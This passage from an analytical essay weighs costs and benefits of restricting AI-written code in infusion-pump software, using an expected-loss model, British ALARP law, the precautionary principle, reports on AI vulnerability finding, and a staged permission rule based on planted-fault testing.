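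Disclosure rules depend on honesty too. It's FOSS reports that Sasha Levin, who took on writing the kernel's policy, promised to document it but didn't commit to enforcing it. The defence department suggests using software to block unlabelled AI-generated code. This can work if the approved assistant logs everything it writes, because the company can compare the log with the submitted code, but the check can't detect an unlabelled function that came from somewhere else.

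Secret use can leave a company worse off than permitted use. If an engineer pastes part of a pump's control code into a personal chatbot account, the company may lose confidential material and has no record of the prompt or the model. Her reviewer doesn't know that she may never have thought the code through. The machinery company's block on external tools reduces this risk on its own network, but it doesn't cover her phone. An approved tool for low-risk work would give her less reason to break the rule.

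Companies can enforce some restrictions without knowing who wrote the code. A server can block an agent's command regardless of the agent's instructions, and a build system can reject a patch that no qualified person has signed. Defra's static analysis rule would be easier to apply if it covered all code, because the check would no longer depend on people disclosing that they had used AI.

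## How to judge whether a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction can be easy to enforce and still do more harm than good. To judge one, a company needs estimates of the harm the restriction prevents and of its cost, and a rule for comparing the two.

### A model of expected loss

The harm depends on how many faults get from the programmer to the patient:

Expected loss = N × f × m × h × L

| Term | Meaning | How well a company can measure it |
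|---|---|---|
| N | Number of changes in a period | Exactly, from its own records |
| f | Share of changes that contain a fault | Fairly well, though it has to estimate the faults its checks missed |
| m | Share of those faults that every check misses | Fairly well, by planting known faults and counting the misses |
| h | Share of the missed faults that are hazardous | Poorly, because nobody has seen the missed faults |
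| L | Loss per event, if each hazardous fault causes one | Roughly, from past accidents, recalls and settlements |

Suppose a pump maker makes 1,000 changes a year without AI and 5% of them are faulty. Its checks miss 2% of the 50 faults, so one escapes. If 1% of escaped faults cause a hazardous event and each event costs $50 million, the expected loss is $0.5 million a year. With AI tools, the company makes 2,000 changes a year with the same fault rate, but its overloaded reviewers miss 5% of the faults.

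| Case | Faulty changes | Escaped faults | Expected loss at $50 million per event | Expected loss at $1 million per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, 2% missed | 50 | 1 | $0.5 million | $10,000 |
| 2,000 changes, 5% missed | 100 | 5 | $2.5 million | $50,000 |
| 2,000 changes, 2% missed | 100 | 2 | $1.0 million | $20,000 |
| 2,000 changes, 1% missed | 100 | 1 | $0.5 million | $10,000 |

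To keep escaped faults at one a year while checking twice as many changes, the team would have to catch 99% of faults instead of 98%, which means halving its miss rate.

If an event costs $50 million, the 1,000 extra changes add $2 million to the expected loss, so each change must be worth more than $2,000 to justify the risk. If an event costs $1 million, they add only $40,000, or $40 each, and a ban would be hard to defend.

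The formula has no term for who wrote the code. Authorship affects the fault rate, but its effect is probably smaller than the variation in the other terms. If AI-assisted changes had 1.7 times as many faults, the ratio CodeRabbit reported for issues in open-source pull requests, the loss would be 1.7 times as high. The fall in detection from 98% to 95% multiplies the loss by 2.5, and the difference in severity multiplies it by 50. Authorship can also affect detection, since AI code arrives faster and may be harder to review, but a company can improve its checks to address that.

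A narrow restriction can prevent most of the harm. Suppose every hazardous fault is in the 200 changes that affect dosing. If reviewers go back to catching 98% of the faults in only those 200 changes, the expected loss falls from $2.5 million to $1 million, and the other 1,800 changes can go through faster.

### What the model leaves out

At 0.05 expected events a year, a company that has weakened its checks still has about a 95% chance of a year without an accident, so its managers will see the savings long before they see the loss. The inputs are also uncertain. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* that some may range by a factor of three or more. If three inputs were each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the $2.5 million could be as much as $67.5 million or as little as about $93,000.

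Estimating h from the faults the team caught may give too low a figure, because hazardous faults may be harder to catch than others. For example, automatic checks catch a misspelled name at once, but they all miss the fault in the pump function that counts clock hours. If 1% of caught faults are hazardous but 10% of missed ones are, the true loss is ten times the estimate.

Faults can also be correlated. A language model that misreads "any one-hour period" may make the same mistake in the dose limit and in the alarm that should warn of an overdose. Engineers may have counted on that alarm as a backup in their hazard analysis. Even if the average loss doesn't change, several accidents at once are worse than the same number spread over decades, because they can overwhelm hospitals and bankrupt the company that owes compensation.

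The formula also adds up the company's savings and the patients' injuries as if they belonged to one person. A patient who never agreed to the risk may get nothing from a faster release. The risk is easier to justify if the same patients benefit, such as when they are waiting for a repair.

Many people also object to putting a price on a life because they fear it turns a death into a business expense. HSE's checklist, using 2003 values, values preventing a death at £1,336,800 and preventing a slight injury at £300. The usual defence is that such figures value small reductions in risk across many people, and that a company sets an implicit price anyway when it decides how many reviewers to hire. That is a good reason to state the figure openly, but it doesn't entitle the company to choose it alone.

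### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law can require employers to adopt a safety measure that costs more than it saves, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), where the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an employer must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

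HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Under its rules of thumb, a safety measure can be reasonable even if it costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth about £9,300, so the owner might reasonably have to spend up to ten times that, or about £93,000. These sums are small for 20 deaths because the explosion is so unlikely. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, they would be ten times larger.

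Suppose the pump maker could cut its missed faults from 5% to 2% by spending $3 million a year on reviewers. If each event costs $50 million, this prevents an expected $1.5 million in losses. The spending would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs twice the expected benefit, but ALARP would require it if costs of up to ten times the benefit were considered proportionate. If each event costs $1 million, the reviewers prevent only $30,000 in expected losses, and spending 100 times that amount is grossly disproportionate.

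HSE doesn't let employers use cost-benefit analysis on its own to justify intolerable risks or poor engineering. Brightmine's *R2P2* describes how HSE sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and negligible. For new technology without established good practice, HSE expects employers to follow existing practice as far as they can and then consider what more they could do. A sensible reading for AI tools is that the usual checks stay until someone shows an alternative is at least as effective. HSE also accepts looser controls when evidence shows a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, so a restriction need not be permanent.

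SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* criticises the ALARP test because the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal one, and predates the 1974 act to which HSE applies it. The test doesn't govern the design of medical devices. EU law requires their makers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which gives them less room to cite cost as a reason not to reduce a risk.

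### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle addresses cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment gives a moderate version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version would ban an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

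The moderate version of the precautionary principle supports temporary limits on AI-written dosing code, because an overdose may be irreversible and nobody has good data on how often AI causes such faults. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict version defeats itself, because refusing to act also carries risks. A company that bans AI until someone proves it safe may keep using old code that nobody has proved safe either.

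HSE uses precaution more narrowly, to decide how to treat uncertain figures. An employer who wants to reject a measure as too expensive has to show that the conclusion still holds under pessimistic assumptions. This version is probably the most useful for a pump maker because it doesn't require certainty from either side.

### The safety cost of not adopting AI

Suppose pumps already in hospitals have a known fault with a 10% chance per year of causing a $50 million accident. If AI tools let the company deliver the repair six months sooner, they prevent an expected loss of $2.5 million. That exceeds the $2 million that extra changes and weaker checking together added to the yearly loss in the model. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on hazardous industries, counts any risk that a safety measure shifts to other people against the measure's benefits. By the same reasoning,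 a restriction's cost should include the harm to patients who wait longer for a repair. AI tools may save little time, though, if most of the wait is for testing and approval.

People also miss faults that AI finds. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, reports that its analyser found all 12 vulnerabilities in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Some had been there for decades. AISLE also found a flaw in CryptoLib, which protects commands sent from Earth to NASA spacecraft. *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* relays the researchers' claim that attackers could have seized control of missions. Fort writes in *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* that the flaw scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity and that AISLE helped ship a fix in four days. These are AISLE's own accounts, but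 they show that serious flaws can remain in critical code despite years of expert attention.

The largest published effort is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

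Repairs have been much slower in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities on its dashboard on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them valid, a category that includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629, about one in eight.

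Sceptics think Anthropic has oversold the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, fewer than the dashboard's total. It also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier 2026, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic argues that publishing them before users have installed a patch would help attackers.

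The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool used across the internet, provide a more direct test. In November 2026 a free Anthropic service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the team concluded:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
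| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. Most of the fixes still took human effort, and eleven bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. The one bad report shows why someone has to check a proposed repair as carefully as any other change.

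In the expected-loss model, finding a fault reduces the loss only after someone fixes it. A pump maker may be better at fixing faults than volunteers because it controls its own code. Anthropic reports that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own software. A safety-critical repair would also need new tests and review.

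Old code can remain in use even when a corrected version exists. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a large US power infrastructure company that found an outdated copy of curl's library on its computers. The curl team couldn't replace it because an unknown application had installed it, and the wrong version might crash that application. AI might help find the application, but the application's maker would still have to release an update.

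AI can also rewrite old code cheaply, but this is no substitute for continuing to repair it. One group says it spent $8,600 converting curl from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. While the AI agents worked, the original project fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still has. Stenberg, who opposes rewrites, calculates that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities his team had confirmed in 2026.

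A company's restriction on its own use of AI doesn't bind attackers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, leaving less time to release a fix. If a pump maker refuses to scan its code with AI, attackers may therefore scan it first.

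These are good arguments against banning AI from all development work, but weaker ones against a rule that stops AI from writing dose limits and lets it check them for faults. Such a rule keeps most of the benefit of using AI to find bugs, though it may still delay repairs to the dosing code.

### Testing the criteria for a restriction

A criterion is useful if a team can apply it before a fault does harm and can use it to identify the changes with the highest expected loss.

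Severity is a practical basis for deciding which functions to restrict, since the hazard analysis already ranks functions by the harm they could cause. But the ranking can miss a harmless-looking function that affects a dangerous one, such as a screen routine that overwrites the stored dose limit. Severity alone is also too blunt, because it would treat a range check that a tool can prove correct the same as an equally severe but complicated dosing rule.

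Those two cases differ in how easily mistakes can be detected. A team can allow AI to draft a critical function if it has a reliable way to catch mistakes, such as a proof against a specification that people have reviewed. If the team plants faults to estimate how many mistakes its checks catch, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those faults resemble real ones.

Whether people can undo an action matters most when deciding what agents are allowed to do. Being able to undo a change shouldn't excuse weak checks on faults that people notice slowly, such as a wrong dose limit.

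The more independent the tests are from the code, the more a team can trust its figure for missed faults. If both are based on the same misreading of the requirements, the tests will pass and the figure will leave out the resulting fault.

The share of planted faults a reviewer finds is better evidence of competence than job title or years of experience, although those are easier to record. The faults should be typical of the work being reviewed, because someone who catches nearly every pointer error may know little about how quickly a drug takes effect.

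A tool's track record is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In the model's AI-assisted case, one change in 40,000 lets a hazardous fault escape. By the 3/p rule, a team would need about 120,000 changes without such a fault to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. At 2,000 changes a year, that would take 60 years, during which the provider would replace the AI model many times. Faults caught in review and testing are much more common, so a team can learn from them sooner.

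The best rule bases the amount of evidence a change needs on how severe a failure would be. The team then judges whether it has that evidence by how easily failures can be detected and how independent its checks are. Agents' permissions on live systems should depend on how easily their actions can be undone. Teams should use reviewer scores to tell whether the checks still work, and give little weight to a clean accident record.

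### Restricting by authorship or by evidence

A rule based on authorship, such as "no AI-written code in the pump", takes little effort to apply and works from the first day. It can also protect against dangers that nobody has thought to measure, including a flaw that one model repeats across many functions, which is an advantage when a company has no data.

A rule against AI-assisted changes can keep out the safer code. Suppose 5% of the changes people write without AI are faulty, and checks miss 2% of those faults. AI-assisted changes are faulty 8% of the time, but stronger checks miss only 1% of their faults. For every 1,000 changes of each kind, an average of one fault escapes from those written without AI and 0.8 from the AI-assisted ones. If the company applied the stronger checks to all code, the average for changes written without AI would fall to 0.5.

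An evidence-based rule requires the same proof of quality from every author and relaxes when results justify it. It costs more than a limit based on authorship and can't work until the team has results. A team under pressure can also manipulate it by planting faults that are easy to find. A company can start with an authorship limit, set the evidence that would end it, and require the same evidence for human-written code of equal severity. NASA's recommendation works partly this way, because a project with an approved safety case can exceed the limit on safety-critical use.

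### A staged rule for an infusion pump team

The following example rule is for a team whose pump software includes all three medical safety classes. Its numbers are suggestions, and the rule does not replace the regulator's requirements.

| Stage | What AI may do | What the team measures | Result that widens permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for faults in code and tests that people wrote | Real faults per AI report, hours spent on reports, reviewers' own detection rate | In 100 reports, AI finds faults people missed, and reviewers' own detection hasn't fallen |
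| 2 | Also draft Class A code, which can't injure anyone | Faults per change, total hours and missed planted faults | The checks catch all of 60 planted faults |
| 3 | Also draft Class B code, which could cause minor injury | The same, for Class B code | The checks catch all of 150 planted faults |
| 4 | Also draft Class C dosing code, if people write the requirements and a safety property that a tool can check | The same, plus any hazardous faults found late in testing | The checks catch all of 300 planted faults, after which the team may make more dosing changes per month |

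At every stage, people review all AI-drafted code, and someone who hasn't seen the code writes its tests from the requirements. The team has to show that Class A and B code can't interfere with dosing. No agent may install software on a pump or change a dose limit in a hospital.

The planted faults go through the full set of checks, since a single reviewer would be unlikely to catch all 60. They should resemble faults in the code that the next stage would open up. By the 3/p rule, catching all 60 supports a claim that the checks miss fewer than 5% of such faults. Catching all of 150 supports a claim of fewer than 2%, and catching all of 300 supports fewer than 1%. If the checks miss one fault at stage 2, the team can still pass if the checks catch all the others in a larger set of about 93. Without that option, people would have more reason to plant faults that are easy to catch.

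NASA recommends measuring human oversight of AI by how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task. The pump team could record both. If reviewers suddenly reject far fewer AI drafts and spend half as long on each, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. A new set of planted faults would help the team tell which.

Permission also has to shrink:

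- If a hazardous fault reaches a pump or turns up only in final testing, the team returns to stage 1 for that kind of code until it knows why the earlier checks failed.
- If faults per change double over a month, the team goes back one stage.
- If reviewers fall behind, AI drafting stops until they catch up.
- If the provider changes the model, the team repeats the current stage's measurements before using the new version for that work.

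Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date should make these decisions. For an urgent repair to a known hazard, that person may let AI draft code that it isn't yet permitted to draft at the current stage, provided the repair still goes through every check. This exception reduces the restriction's harm to patients who are already at risk.

Preparing and scoring the 300 planted faults at stage 4 would cost $60,000 if each takes two hours at $100 an hour. Suppose this helps the team cut missed faults from 5% to 2% for a year. At $50 million per event, it would prevent $1.5 million in expected losses, or 25 times its cost. At $1 million per event, it would prevent only $30,000, half its cost, and a smaller trial would make more sense.
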